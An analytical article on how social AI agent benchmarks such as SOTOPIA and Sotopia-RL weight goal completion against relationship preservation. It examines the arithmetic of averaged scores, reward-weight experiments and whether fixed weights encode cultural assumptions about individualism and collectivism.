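# Goal completion and relationship preservation in the scoring of social AI agents across cultures

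## How a conversation becomes a single social score

A social AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model, that holds a conversation to get something done with another party, such as agreeing a price, settling whose turn it is to drive, or talking a friend into a favour. Researchers compare these agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method. Conversations are harder to score than mathematics or programming because a conversation can go well in one respect and badly in another. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the tension between pursuing a goal and preserving a relationship as the central difficulty of social skill. In its example, a teammate declines to help. An agent that keeps pressing may get closer to its goal but strains the relationship, while one that gives up at once stays on good terms but doesn't get the help.

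A common approach is to score several aspects of the conversation separately and then add up the weighted scores. The weights determine how much harm to a relationship a given amount of goal success can offset. People differ over this trade-off, and many psychologists expect the differences to follow cultural lines. If they do, a benchmark with one fixed set of weights may favour one culture's idea of a successful interaction over another's.

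### One episode in SOTOPIA

Much of the technical work uses SOTOPIA, a simulated social environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built from 90 scenarios and 40 invented characters. In one scenario, a person is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100, and another person is interested. Both agents know this, but only the buyer sees the instruction to get the chair for $80, and only the seller sees the instruction to sell it for $90. No price satisfies both, so at least one must fall short of their goal unless they find something other than money to trade.

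Each agent also receives a character to play, with a name, age, gender, occupation, personality traits, moral and personal values, a decision-making style and a secret. The possible personal values include conformity and tradition, but the profile has no entry for nationality or cultural background. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see each other's full profile except the secret, acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing.

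The agents then take turns, and at each turn an agent can speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. Each conversation is called an episode. It ends when an agent leaves or after 20 turns, a limit Zhou and colleagues chose because people normally finish most of the tasks within it.

After the conversation ends, a separate language model, the judge, reads it and gives each agent a whole-number score on each of seven dimensions, with a written reason for each score. The original judge was GPT-4, whose scores matched those of human raters better on some dimensions than on others.

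| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion (GOAL) | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability (BEL) | 0 to 10 | Whether the agent behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge (KNO) | 0 to 10 | How much new and important information the agent gained |
| Relationship (REL) | -5 to 5 | How the conversation changed the agent's relationships and standing |
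| Financial and material benefits (FIN) | -5 to 5 | What the agent gained or lost materially |
| Secret (SEC) | -10 to 0 | Whether the agent gave away something it meant to keep private |
| Social rules (SOC) | -10 to 0 | Whether the agent broke social norms or laws |

Two of these dimensions matter most for the question of culture. One is GOAL, "the extent to which the agent achieved their goals", which the judge assesses after first restating those goals. An agent can achieve a goal to different degrees. For example, in the bargaining scenarios that Zhou and colleagues generated from a template, the agent's instructions mention a penalty for missing the target price by a wide margin and a bonus for beating it.

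For REL, the judge considers what relationship the two parties had before the conversation and how it changed. It then decides whether the agent's conduct helped "preserve or enhance" its personal relationships and whether it affected the agent's social status or reputation. A positive score means improvement, a negative score means damage, and zero means little changed. REL therefore combines the relationship between two people with the social standing of one of them. GOAL covers only the agent's own aims. If a seller leaves feeling cheated, the buyer's total falls mainly through REL, and only if the judge notices.

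The overall score is the plain average of the seven:

overall = (GOAL + BEL + KNO + REL + FIN + SEC + SOC) / 7

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged 7.62 on GOAL, 9.28 on BEL, 3.73 on KNO, 1.94 on REL, 0.81 on FIN, -0.14 on SEC and -0.07 on SOC. The mean of these seven scores is 3.31, on a scale from about -4.3 to 5.7. The mean weights every dimension equally, so a point gained on GOAL cancels a point lost on REL.

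The environment does not require combining the dimension scores into a single number. Zhou and colleagues formally define the outcome of an episode as a vector, with a separate number for each dimension. They print the dimensions side by side and use the average for quick comparisons between pairs of models. Wang and colleagues likewise report goal achievement and relationship change separately and leave readers to weigh them. A single number is still very useful for ranking or training agents.

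### From measurement to reward

Reinforcement learning uses the same score to train an agent rather than only measure it. A model acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the model so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. The model's way of choosing its next action is called its policy. In a conversation, the action is usually one utterance, which the policy chooses based on the dialogue so far and the agent's private goal.

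Zhou and colleagues suggested that the judge's scores could supply such rewards, and other researchers soon took up the idea. *SAVOIR* (2026) traces a line of training methods from 2024 onwards, beginning with agents that imitated good conversations and then learned from their own. The methods differ in how they turn seven scores into a reward, which matters here because this step determines how much each score counts.

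*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes the most direct approach. One model plays both parties, GPT-5 scores each party on all seven dimensions at the end, and the combined score becomes that party's reward. *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) rescales each dimension to run from 0 to 1 and then takes the plain average. Since all seven ranges are ten points wide, the rescaling does not change their relative weights. *ALSO* does not retrain the language model, but uses the averaged score as a reward that helps choose among written strategies for steering the agent from turn to turn. One strategy is to hint at better alternatives and push the other side to agree quickly. Another is to protect the other side's face, the social standing a person claims before others, by acknowledging their position before stating one's own.

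In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) score each utterance, because a score for a whole episode gives little indication of which remarks helped. They use a language model to read the finished conversation and assign each utterance a share of the credit between 0 and 1. The utterance's score is this share multiplied by the episode's score, so an utterance with a credit of 0.5 in an episode that earned 9 on GOAL gets 4.5. They do the same for other dimensions, bring the results to a common scale, and combine them in a weighted average with an adjustable weight for each dimension.

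Yu and colleagues then train a reward model, a second model that predicts these combined scores from the conversation so far, because the outcome of an episode is not yet known during live training. The agent first learns to imitate GPT conversations. It then trains with GRPO, an algorithm that compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. They propose raising the weight on relationships for therapeutic dialogue and on knowledge for tutoring, but give no example of adjusting the weights for culture.

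The plain average weights the seven dimensions equally, but training methods often give goal completion more weight. Yu and colleagues call goal completion the primary training signal and the other six dimensions auxiliary. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward for each response mainly on goal completion. It uses a different reward, for following a planned strategy, only when the candidate responses hardly differ in goal progress. So at least two fixed weightings are in use, an equal one and one that puts goals first. A poor choice of weighting misleads readers when it is used in a league table, and when it is used in training it shapes the agent's behavior and so affects the people who later talk to it.

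### Conflict styles, individualism and collectivism

Psychologists had been separating goals from relationships long before anyone scored a chatbot. The best-known scheme has two axes. Kilmann, in *An Overview of the TKI Assessment Tool*, defines assertiveness as the extent to which a person tries to satisfy their own concerns, and cooperativeness as the extent to which they try to satisfy the other person's. Combinations of the two give five styles of handling conflict, which the chair can illustrate:

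- Competing is assertive and uncooperative. The buyer insists on $80 and uses whatever leverage is to hand.
- Accommodating is unassertive and cooperative. The buyer pays what the seller wants.
- Avoiding is neither assertive nor cooperative. The buyer changes the subject or leaves.
- Collaborating is both. The buyer finds out that the seller needs the patio cleared today, and offers to take the chair and a broken table for $80.
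- Compromising sits in the middle on both axes. They settle at $85.

Other researchers use different labels for much the same styles. *School Bullying Is Not a Conflict*, for instance, uses "integrating" for collaborating, "obliging" for accommodating and "dominating" for competing.

Assertiveness corresponds only loosely to GOAL, and cooperativeness to REL. Kilmann's axes describe what a person tries to do, whereas the SOTOPIA scores describe how things turned out. Cooperativeness also means trying to satisfy the other person's wishes, which is different from preserving the relationship. For example, Kilmann's scheme classes avoiding as uncooperative because it leaves the other side's concerns unmet, yet people often drop a subject to stay on good terms. The scheme has no axis for relational harmony (the absence of open conflict and the upkeep of good relations) as an end in itself.

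Cultural differences here are usually described in terms of individualism and collectivism. People in individualist cultures tend to put personal goals first, while people in collectivist cultures tend to put the group's goals and ties first. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede made the contrast famous in the 1980s by scoring whole countries on it. Researchers commonly link it to the five styles. *Leadership style, conflict management behavior, and self-regulation among Uzbek managers* reports that earlier studies consistently found that individualist cultures prefer competing and collaborating, while collectivist cultures prefer accommodating and avoiding. *Interpersonal Harmony and Conflict for Chinese People* gives a similar summary but adds compromising to the collectivist styles, and cautions that people typically combine several styles in one conflict.

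The contrast between an individualist West and a collectivist East is less well supported than its popularity suggests. *Individualism–Collectivism*, by Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, describes growing concern about the validity of Hofstede's country scores and offers a new index covering 102 countries and territories. According to Chicago Booth's *The Danger of Resentment and Social Exclusion*, surveys have repeatedly failed to show the expected difference, and some have even made the United States look more collectivist than Japan. The psychologist Thomas Talhelm and his co-researchers attribute this to a faulty definition of collectivism, which they argue is about responsibility towards close friends and family.

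Collectivism does not mean general warmth either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong* reports a study in which people in China were more likely than Americans to be vigilant towards members of their own group. A person can also feel strong duties to a cousin and none to a stranger selling a chair. So a collectivist culture does not necessarily want more weight on REL in every episode.

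### Three claims to test

The charge that fixed weights carry a cultural bias bundles together several claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

The most basic claim is that people in different cultures weigh goals and relationships differently. Surveys and negotiation experiments can test this if they measure how much of one people will give up for the other. A preference for a polite style is weak evidence, since a buyer may be polite to get a better price.

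A difference between cultures does not by itself show that the fixed weights match some cultures better than others. People within one country may disagree so widely that no national weighting means much, or the equal average may suit nobody in particular. Testing whether the weights match some cultures better requires comparing the trade-off built into the score with the trade-offs that people in each place would accept. It also requires a judge that recognises damage to a relationship when people from that place would.

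Finally, the mismatch has to make a practical difference, by changing which agent ranks higher or how a trained agent behaves. It cannot always change the ranking. In the original comparison by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 came first on both GOAL and REL, followed on both by GPT-3.5, Llama-2 and MPT, so any positive weights on those two dimensions alone would produce the same order. When people faced GPT-4 in 20 especially hard tasks, they averaged 5.95 on GOAL and 0.60 on REL, while GPT-4 averaged 4.85 and 0.70. On those two dimensions, GPT-4 would rank higher only if a relationship point were worth more than eleven goal points, and its lead on REL was not statistically significant. For training, the most informative experiment is to train two agents identically except for the weights and compare how they treat the other party.

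## What follows from the arithmetic of the average

A rule that adds up weighted dimensions has the form

total = g × GOAL + r × REL + the five other weighted scores

where g and r are nominal weights, the numbers that multiply each dimension. If an agent gives up one goal point, its total falls by g, and it needs g / r relationship points to get back to where it was. That ratio is the exchange rate between the two dimensions. In the plain average every weight is 1/7, so the exchange rate is 1. Doubling the weight on GOAL raises it to 2, and a lost goal point then takes two relationship points to repair.

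Suppose two agents score the same on everything except these two dimensions. Agent A bargains hard and finishes with GOAL 9 and REL -1. Agent B gives some ground and finishes with GOAL 6 and REL 3. With equal weights, B wins 9 to 8. With a weight of 2 on GOAL and 1 on REL, A wins 17 to 15. A leads by three goal points and trails by four relationship points, so the agents tie when GOAL weighs 4/3 as much as REL, and A wins at any higher ratio. Of two people who read the same conversations, one who values a goal point at 1.2 relationship points should therefore prefer B, and one who values it at 1.5 should prefer A.

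Published results contain reversals of this kind. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, compared eight agents on 450 SOTOPIA episodes. Their own method, TACT, which trains an agent to reach its goals in fewer words, scored highest on GOAL at 5.611. SFT+SDPO, which learns from comparisons between better and worse stretches of dialogue, came second at 5.276 but led on REL (1.489 to 0.818) and on the overall score (2.793 to 2.711). Its total over the six dimensions other than GOAL was 0.910 points higher than TACT's, so TACT overtakes it only when GOAL weighs more than about 2.7 times (0.910 / 0.335) as much as each of the others.

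On the 70 hardest episodes, the same calculation gives about 1.4, mainly because TACT's lead on GOAL is wider there. The switching point therefore depends on the mix of scenarios as well as on the agents. It is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals for the two overall scores overlap. The difference in how the two agents affect relationships is better supported, because their confidence intervals for REL on the full set do not overlap.

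Li and colleagues report a similar split between ALSO, their method for choosing conversational strategies, and AMPO, which trains an agent to decide how much to reason before it replies. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AMPO. ALSO has the higher overall score (3.58 to 3.54), but AMPO has the higher GOAL score (7.85 to 7.26). A weight of roughly 1.5 on GOAL would reverse the overall ranking.

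### Nominal and effective weight

Dimensions with equal nominal weights can influence a ranking unequally, because their influence also depends on how widely their scores vary. A dimension on which every agent scores the same adds a constant to every total, so it does not affect the ranking, however large its weight. A dimension's effective weight is how much it contributes to the differences between totals. If the standard deviation of GOAL scores is twice that of REL scores, and the two are uncorrelated, GOAL accounts for four-fifths of the variance of their equally weighted sum.

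Statisticians know this problem from composite indicators, the indices that rank countries or universities by adding up many measurements. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, proposed measuring a variable's importance by the share of the index's variance that it accounts for on its own:

importance of d = Var(E[total | d]) / Var(total)

The numerator is the variance, across values of d, of the average total at each value. In six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, this measure showed that the importance designers declared for a variable often differed greatly from its actual influence. Correlations between the variables sometimes meant that no set of non-negative weights could produce the declared importance.

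The original SOTOPIA results are too few for a proper variance analysis, but the gaps between agents give a rough idea. The table below splits three gaps in the summed score into their parts. The 2023 figures, from Zhou and colleagues, are a historical example because far stronger models have replaced all the agents tested. The 2026 figures are from Gong and colleagues.

| Dimension | GPT-4 minus MPT (2023) | GPT-4 minus GPT-3.5 (2023) | SFT+SDPO minus TACT (2026) |
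|---|---|---|---|
| GOAL | 3.52 | 1.17 | -0.335 |
| BEL | 3.11 | 0.13 | 0.104 |
| KNO | 1.62 | 0.33 | 0.129 |
| REL | 1.36 | 0.71 | 0.671 |
| FIN | 0.53 | 0.35 | -0.194 |
| SOC | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| SEC | -0.07 | -0.06 | 0.091 |
| Sum | 10.09 | 2.64 | 0.575 |

GOAL accounts for 35% of the gap in average score between GPT-4 and MPT, and REL accounts for 13%, although each has a nominal weight of one-seventh, or 14%. Believability accounts for another 31%, mostly because MPT struggled to stay in character. GPT-3.5 had no such trouble, and in the gap between it and GPT-4, believability accounts for only 5% and REL for 27%. In the 2026 comparison, REL accounts for more than the whole gap. Across all eight agents in that experiment, REL scores vary more than scores on any other dimension.

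The plain average therefore does not necessarily favour goals in its effective weights. It did when the agents included both strong and weak models, but it may not when they are closely matched and differ mainly in manner. The exchange rate is 1 in both cases. It describes the trade-off one agent faces in one conversation, while the effective weights describe what determines the ranking of agents. A complaint about cultural bias in how agents learn to behave concerns the exchange rate, while a complaint about which model ranks first involves both.

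### Rescaling by the full range

One might hope to remove the problem by putting all the dimensions on a common scale. Li and colleagues do this for the reward in ALSO, using the formula

reward = (1/7) × the sum of (score - minimum) / (maximum - minimum)

Since every range is 10 points wide, each division is by 10, and the seven minimums add up to -30. The formula therefore reduces to

reward = overall / 10 + 3/7

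An agent with an overall score of 3.31 gets a reward of about 0.76. Because the conversion is linear with a positive slope, it preserves the ranking of agents and leaves the exchange rate at 1. Dividing each dimension's scores by their observed spread would change the exchange rate, because the spread differs between dimensions. The rescaling in Sotopia-RL has to be checked for this effect.

The rescaling does change percentage gains. Li and colleagues report that ALSO improved the overall score on hard scenarios by 16.60%, from 3.02 to 3.53. The same improvement is about 7% on the 0-to-1 scale of their reward formula. Zero on the overall scale has no particular meaning, so neither percentage is the right one, and readers can learn very little from a percentage gain in the overall score.

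The designers chose to give the ranges equal widths. If REL ran from -1 to 1, the difference between the worst and best relationship outcomes would have a fifth of its present effect on a plain average. Shifting a range without changing its width doesn't affect comparisons within one table, but it does affect comparisons between tables. If a judge scored FIN from 0 to 10 instead of -5 to 5, the possible overall scores would run from about -3.6 to 6.4 instead of -4.3 to 5.7, so totals from the two versions would not be comparable.

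### Choices that come before the weights

Several decisions about what to score affect the trade-off before anyone sets a weight. One is to assign goals to individuals. Zhou and colleagues describe these goals as the primary drivers of an agent's behavior, and none of the seven dimensions measures how well the pair did together. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, two characters divide some fruit. Without strategy advice they leave an apple unclaimed, for a joint value of 10, and with advice they share out everything, for a joint value of 14. A person who wanted both of them to come away content would see that outcome reflected only indirectly, in their own score.

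A scenario writer can, however, make the relationship part of the goal. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a homeowner has to tell a cousin's partner that they are no longer welcome in the house. The partner's goal is to stay while keeping on good terms with the homeowner and the cousin, so a quarrel can lose the partner points on both GOAL and REL. The homeowner's goal does not include staying on good terms, so the homeowner loses points only on REL. A quarrel can therefore lower the partner's overall score more than the homeowner's, even though the nominal weights are the same for both.

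The timing of the score also matters, because the judge scores REL at the end of a single episode. Zhou and colleagues say they restricted themselves to goals within a short timespan. Resentment that surfaces a week later, or a favour the other party returns next month, can enter the score only as the judge's guess. This limit probably matters most where people see a conversation as one step in a long relationship.

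Zhou and colleagues explain that following social rules and keeping secrets should be a baseline, so an agent can lose points on them but never gain any. But SOC also covers rituals, and in some settings people value careful observance of a ritual as an achievement. An agent that greets an elder with exactly the right formality scores 0 on SOC, the same as one that merely avoids being rude, so any credit for the greeting has to come through REL. The four models in the 2023 comparison averaged between -0.07 and -0.11 on SOC, so the dimension had almost no effective weight.

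Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar tension in the treatment of secrets, since revealing one can build trust and improve a relationship. An agent that confides in a friend may gain on REL and lose on SEC. REL can rise to 5 at most, while SEC can fall to -10, so even the highest REL score can't offset the lowest SEC score.

The last of these choices is which score to emphasize. In the AMPO paper, Wang and colleagues call GOAL "the primary metric in our study", and the 15.6% gain over GPT-4o in their abstract is measured on GOAL in the hard scenarios. The 2026 paper on hierarchical reasoning by Wang and colleagues leads with a 7.32% gain on GOAL, and Gong and colleagues also lead with the highest GOAL score. All of these papers also report overall scores, so readers can check those too. But ranking agents by GOAL alone gives REL a weight of zero, so damage to a relationship cannot offset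 any gain in GOAL.

The choice can determine a paper's conclusion. The AMPO paper tests four depths of reasoning and reports that performance rises with depth. On hard scenarios, GOAL rises at each step, from 7.08 with no reasoning to 7.62 with the deepest. But the overall score is highest with no reasoning (3.40), drops to 2.80 at the next level, and recovers only to 3.31 at the deepest. GOAL would have to weigh a little over twice as much as each other dimension for the deepest reasoning to score higher overall than no reasoning.

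### Whether equal weights already favour harmony

A defender of the plain average could answer that it already gives relationships generous weight. An agent can make up for losing a whole goal point, a tenth of the scale, by leaving the other party slightly better disposed. Under equal weights, B beats A and SFT+SDPO beats TACT. On hard scenarios, ALSO raised GOAL by 0.59 and REL by 1.11 over an agent without strategy advice, so relationships contributed nearly twice as much to its improvement as goals did.

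This is a fair point against assuming that the plain average must be individualist, but it does not establish that the average favours harmony, because the other five dimensions also affect how a bargain is scored. A buyer who holds out for a low price does better on GOAL and often on FIN, so a single success can earn points twice. Suppose that A's hard bargaining also brings it one more FIN point than B. The two agents then tie at 9, and if the difference is two FIN points, A wins. In bargaining scenarios, it may in practice take more than one relationship point to offset a goal point. When the goal itself includes staying on good terms, the double counting favours the relationship.

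Neither scale has a natural unit, either. One point on GOAL equals one point on REL only in the sense that both scales have eleven steps. People may disagree about whether moving from "nothing changed" to "slightly better" is worth a tenth of one's goal, and the arithmetic cannot show who is right. To claim that equal weights favour harmony, one needs to know how much goal completion people would trade for a given improvement in the relationship.

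Another defence is based on believability (BEL), which rewards an agent for acting in line with its character's personality and values, which can include conformity and tradition. An agent playing someone who hates confrontation should therefore gain on BEL by giving way, which would offset some of its loss on GOAL. In principle, one set of weights can then accommodate different ideas of good conduct, because the standard depends on the character.

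In practice there is little room for such a gain. GPT-4 averaged 9.28 on BEL in 2023, so an agent can score at most 0.72 points above that average, which is too little to offset a loss of three goal points. BEL could still work as a penalty if the judge marked down a conformist character for bargaining ruthlessly. But the judge would have to detect the mismatch, and GPT-4's ratings followed human ratings less closely on BEL than on GOAL. The profile would also have to mention the relevant value. Because it leaves out cultural background, the judge has to infer what is natural for the character from the rest of the profile.

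### What no set of weights can express

A person may hold that one should get as much as one can so long as nobody leaves humiliated. Below that limit no gain is acceptable, and above it the relationship hardly matters. A weighted sum cannot represent this view. With equal weights, five more goal points offset a fall in REL from 0 to -5. REL would need more than ten times the weight of GOAL to ensure that even a ten-point gain in GOAL could not offset the loss of one relationship point. That weight would also apply when comparing two friendly outcomes, where the person would have considered only the goal. Gong and colleagues state that their average defines no threshold of social sufficiency.

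Averaging over episodes also hides whether any single episode crossed a threshold. An agent that scores 4 on REL in half its conversations and -4 in the other half averages 0, the same as an agent that never changes a relationship. A limit on damage to relationships therefore has to apply to each episode's score before averaging.

Under a weighted sum, a compromise may never rank first, whatever positive weights are used. An agent C with GOAL 7 and REL 1, added to the earlier example, would have a better relationship score than A and a better goal score than B, so neither would beat it on both dimensions. But a mixture of two parts B and one part A has GOAL 7 and REL 1.67, which equals C's goal score and exceeds its relationship score. For any positive weights, at least one of A and B must therefore have a higher total than C.

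| Agent | GOAL | REL | Equal weights | GOAL weighted 4/3 | GOAL weighted 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | -1 | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 8 | 10.3 | 15 |

The frontier is the mathematical term for the set of outcomes that no other outcome beats on every dimension. Where it bends inwards, as it does at C, it is non-convex, and a weighted sum can never pick a point in the dent. Someone who wants at least 7 on the goal and no harm to the relationship would still choose C, because A harms the relationship and B scores below 7 on the goal. Such compromises are common in ordinary life, but training an agent on a weighted sum does not encourage them if the outcomes on either side score higher.

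The simplest alternative is a floor on each dimension. An evaluator rejects any episode with REL below 0, say, and ranks the rest on GOAL or on a sum. This rule expresses the view about humiliation directly, but the cultural question becomes where to set the floor and who decides that a conversation fell below it. The rule is also sensitive to small errors, since a judge that gives -1 instead of 0 turns a pass into a failure.

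Multiplying the scores is less abrupt. With both dimensions rescaled to run from 0 to 1, A gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, B gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and C gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. C now ranks above A, with which it tied under equal weights. With a product, the exchange rate between goal and relationship points depends on the current scores. Near A's scores, 0.44 of a relationship point makes up for a lost goal point, because A's relationship score is so low that a small gain raises it by a large proportion. Near B's scores, it takes 1.33 relationship points. A product can sometimes rank a compromise first when no weighted sum would, though here B still ranks first. The drawback of a product is that the ranking depends on where each scale starts, so moving the zero of REL can reverse it, while a ranking by sums would stay the same.

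Existing techniques are enough for all of this. The AMPO paper multiplies the reward for goal progress by a factor that shrinks when a reply runs too long, and it gives any reply in the wrong format a flat penalty of -2, regardless of progress. The hierarchical-reasoning paper multiplies its reward by a factor that shrinks when the agent repeats itself. Researchers have already decided that no amount of goal progress excuses bad formatting, and they could treat a ruined relationship the same way.

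An evaluator can also report all seven scores without combining them. Readers can then see every trade-off and apply their own weights, but this doesn't settle whether A or B is better, and most training algorithms need a single number. A useful compromise would be to report the seven scores along with the weight at which the ranking changes. For example, TACT leads SFT+SDPO only if GOAL weighs more than 2.7 times as much as each other dimension. Readers could then see whether their own weighting is close to that threshold.

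### When the same people meet again

A longer series of conversations might seem to make the weights unnecessary. If damage to a relationship has consequences, they should appear later as failed goals, and one could count those instead of asking a judge to rate the relationship. Suppose A's three-point advantage over B in the first meeting causes a grudge that lowers A's goal score by half a point in every later meeting. The advantage is gone after six more meetings. Over 39 more, a loss of less than a tenth of a point per meeting would be enough to erase it.

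*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) is a benchmark that could in principle measure this. It puts the same two characters through 40 consecutive episodes and gives each a memory of the earlier ones. In some scenarios, one character repeatedly asks the other to donate, each time to a different charity, and a person who has already given may be less willing to give again. With complete transcripts as memory, the tested models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, scored lower on both GOAL and BEL as the series went on. Scores improved when the memory instead held a short summary of each episode, covering what happened, which negotiating techniques worked and what the character had learned about the other. In harder scenarios that depended on remembering the past, the agents still scored well below humans on GOAL.

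But Goel and Zhu score only GOAL and BEL, not REL. A falling GOAL score could mean that the other character had grown resentful or that the model was losing track of a long history, and they attribute it to the lost history. Their experiment therefore does not show how many future goal points a relationship point is worth. Even if it did, the answer would suit only people who value good relations for the benefits they bring. Someone who values harmony for its own sake would count the quarrel as a loss even if the two never met again.

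The benchmark also adds a cultural assumption. Goel and Zhu found that GPT-4 was too generous with BEL late in a series, so they gave it a checklist of eight faults and deducted five points for each, down to a minimum of zero. One fault is failing to leave promptly once both characters have achieved their goals. Goel and Zhu had noticed agents drifting into unrelated topics at that point and considered it unnatural. The rule is reasonable for a language model that rambles, but where people expect to sit and talk for a while after the business is done, an agent loses five points out of ten for being polite. GPT-4 agreed with Goel and Zhu's manual check on this item in 78 cases out of 100, the lowest agreement for any item.

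## Training experiments that change the reward weights

A reward weight affects an agent's behavior only if changing the weight changes what the agent learns in training. The Sotopia-RL and SocialRL experiments come closest to testing this, though neither compares cultures.

### From an episode's scores to a reward for one utterance

For Sotopia-RL, Yu and colleagues started with conversations that GPT-4o held with itself in 100 scenarios. GPT-4o then rated how much each utterance mattered for one dimension at a time, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a large one, and these ratings set the utterance's share of the episode's score. Rating with hindsight raised the trained agent's GOAL score in the hard scenarios, from 6.69 when GPT-4o was given only the dialogue up to each utterance to 7.81 when it was given the whole conversation.

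The next step puts the dimensions on a common scale:

rescaled score = (utterance score - lowest) / (highest - lowest)

The rescaling uses the lowest and highest scores observed in the data, not the ends of the official range, and this changes the exchange rate between goal and relationship points. Suppose utterance scores run from 0 to 10 on GOAL but only from -1 to 4 on REL. A goal point then adds a tenth to the rescaled score and a relationship point adds a fifth, so with equal weights, half a relationship point makes up for a lost goal point. Doubling the weight on GOAL would only restore the exchange rate of 1 that the plain average has. The observed range presumably comes from the whole training set. If it came from a single conversation, the episode's score would cancel out of the formula, and a GOAL score of 9 would bring no more reward than a score of 3.

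The reward is then a weighted average of three dimensions:

reward = (g × GOAL + k × KNO + r × REL) / 3

where all three scores are rescaled and, in the main version, all three weights are 1. After the imitation stage, the agent, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 candidate replies at each point in a dialogue. The reward model predicts the reward for each reply, and GRPO compares the predictions within the group:

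advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely. The division cancels any common factor in the weights, so only their ratios matter. A dimension's effective weight also depends on how much the 16 replies differ on it.

Yu and colleagues chose the three dimensions with goal completion in mind. They report that adding believability as a fourth lowered the GOAL score on hard scenarios from 7.81 to 6.30. They were therefore looking for the weights that make an agent best at achieving its goals. The weights that would make an agent seem considerate to other people might be different.

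### Training on one dimension at a time

Before combining the dimensions, Yu and colleagues trained a separate agent on each one. The table gives results on the 14 hard scenarios, with the imitation-only agent as the partner and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Reward used in training | GOAL | REL | KNO | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 | 3.16 |
| BEL | 6.93 | 2.66 | 4.56 | 3.37 |
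| KNO | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 | 3.61 |
| GOAL | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 | 3.49 |
| REL | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 | 3.60 |
| GOAL, KNO and REL equally | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 | 3.80 |

An agent trained only to improve relationships (REL) reached its goals as well as one trained only to reach its goals (GOAL), and it preserved relationships much better. The same holds across all 90 scenarios, where the REL-trained agent scored 8.33 on GOAL and 3.95 on REL, compared with 8.11 and 3.11 for the GOAL-trained agent. The REL-trained agent therefore ranks higher under any positive weighting of these two dimensions, so people who disagree about how much each should count would still agree about which agent is better.

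The only trade-off is between the REL-trained agent and the agent trained on all three rewards. On hard scenarios, the agent trained on all three scores 0.57 higher on GOAL and 0.20 lower on REL. Counting only those two dimensions, the REL-trained agent is preferable if one REL point is worth more than 2.85 GOAL points. On all 90 scenarios, the threshold is about 1.7.

### Changing the weights

Yu and colleagues also doubled each of the three weights in turn. Here are their results in full:

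| Weights | GOAL | REL | KNO | BEL | FIN | SEC | SOC | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *14 hard scenarios* | | | | | | | | |
| Equal | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 | 9.01 | 1.16 | -0.26 | -0.06 | 3.80 |
| GOAL doubled | 7.05 | 2.43 | 4.98 | 8.95 | 0.68 | -0.71 | -0.22 | 3.31 |
| KNO doubled | 7.41 | 3.06 | 5.19 | 9.00 | 0.76 | -0.17 | -0.04 | 3.60 |
| REL doubled | 7.27 | 3.00 | 5.95 | 8.99 | 0.83 | -0.33 | -0.06 | 3.67 |
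| Equal, with BEL added | 6.30 | 2.16 | 4.50 | 8.78 | 0.61 | -0.07 | -0.04 | 3.18 |
| *All 90 scenarios* | | | | | | | | |
| Equal | 8.57 | 3.81 | 6.00 | 8.99 | 0.93 | -0.61 | -0.08 | 3.94 |
| GOAL doubled | 8.12 | 3.23 | 5.74 | 8.96 | 0.72 | -1.31 | -0.28 | 3.60 |
| KNO doubled | 8.45 | 3.58 | 6.08 | 8.95 | 0.77 | -1.18 | -0.33 | 3.76 |
| REL doubled | 8.35 | 3.60 | 6.26 | 8.98 | 0.90 | -0.74 | -0.09 | 3.90 |
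| Equal, with BEL added | 7.11 | 2.61 | 5.03 | 8.78 | 0.53 | -0.08 | -0.06 | 3.41 |

Doubling the weight on GOAL lowered GOAL on hard scenarios from 7.81 to 7.05, and doubling the weight on REL lowered REL from 3.41 to 3.00. KNO was highest when the weight on REL was doubled. A mix-up between the KNO and REL labels would explain the KNO result, but not the drop in GOAL.

If training found the best possible agent for each set of weights, these drops could not happen. Let x be the best agent when a dimension D has weight w, let y be the best agent when D has the larger weight v, and let H be the rest of the total. Since each agent is the best for its own weights,

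w × D(x) + H(x) ≥ w × D(y) + H(y)

v × D(y) + H(y) ≥ v × D(x) + H(x)

Adding the two lines gives (v - w) × (D(y) - D(x)) ≥ 0, so y scores at least as high on D as x does. Raising a dimension's weight therefore can't lower the best agent's score on it. The drops must come from something else, such as chance, training that stopped short of the best agent, or a gap between the reward model's predictions and the judge's later scores.

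The falls in GOAL could well be due to chance. The table has one result per weighting and no measure of spread, and the hard set has only 14 scenarios. With GPT-4o as the partner, the equal-weight agent scores 7.17 on GOAL in the main results and 7.39 in the appendix, apparently with the same setup. Wang and colleagues repeated each of their SocialRL evaluations on the hard scenarios five times, and the standard deviation of the goal score was typically about 0.3. If that applied here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the falls of 0.40 and 0.54 would be unremarkable and the fall of 0.76 borderline.

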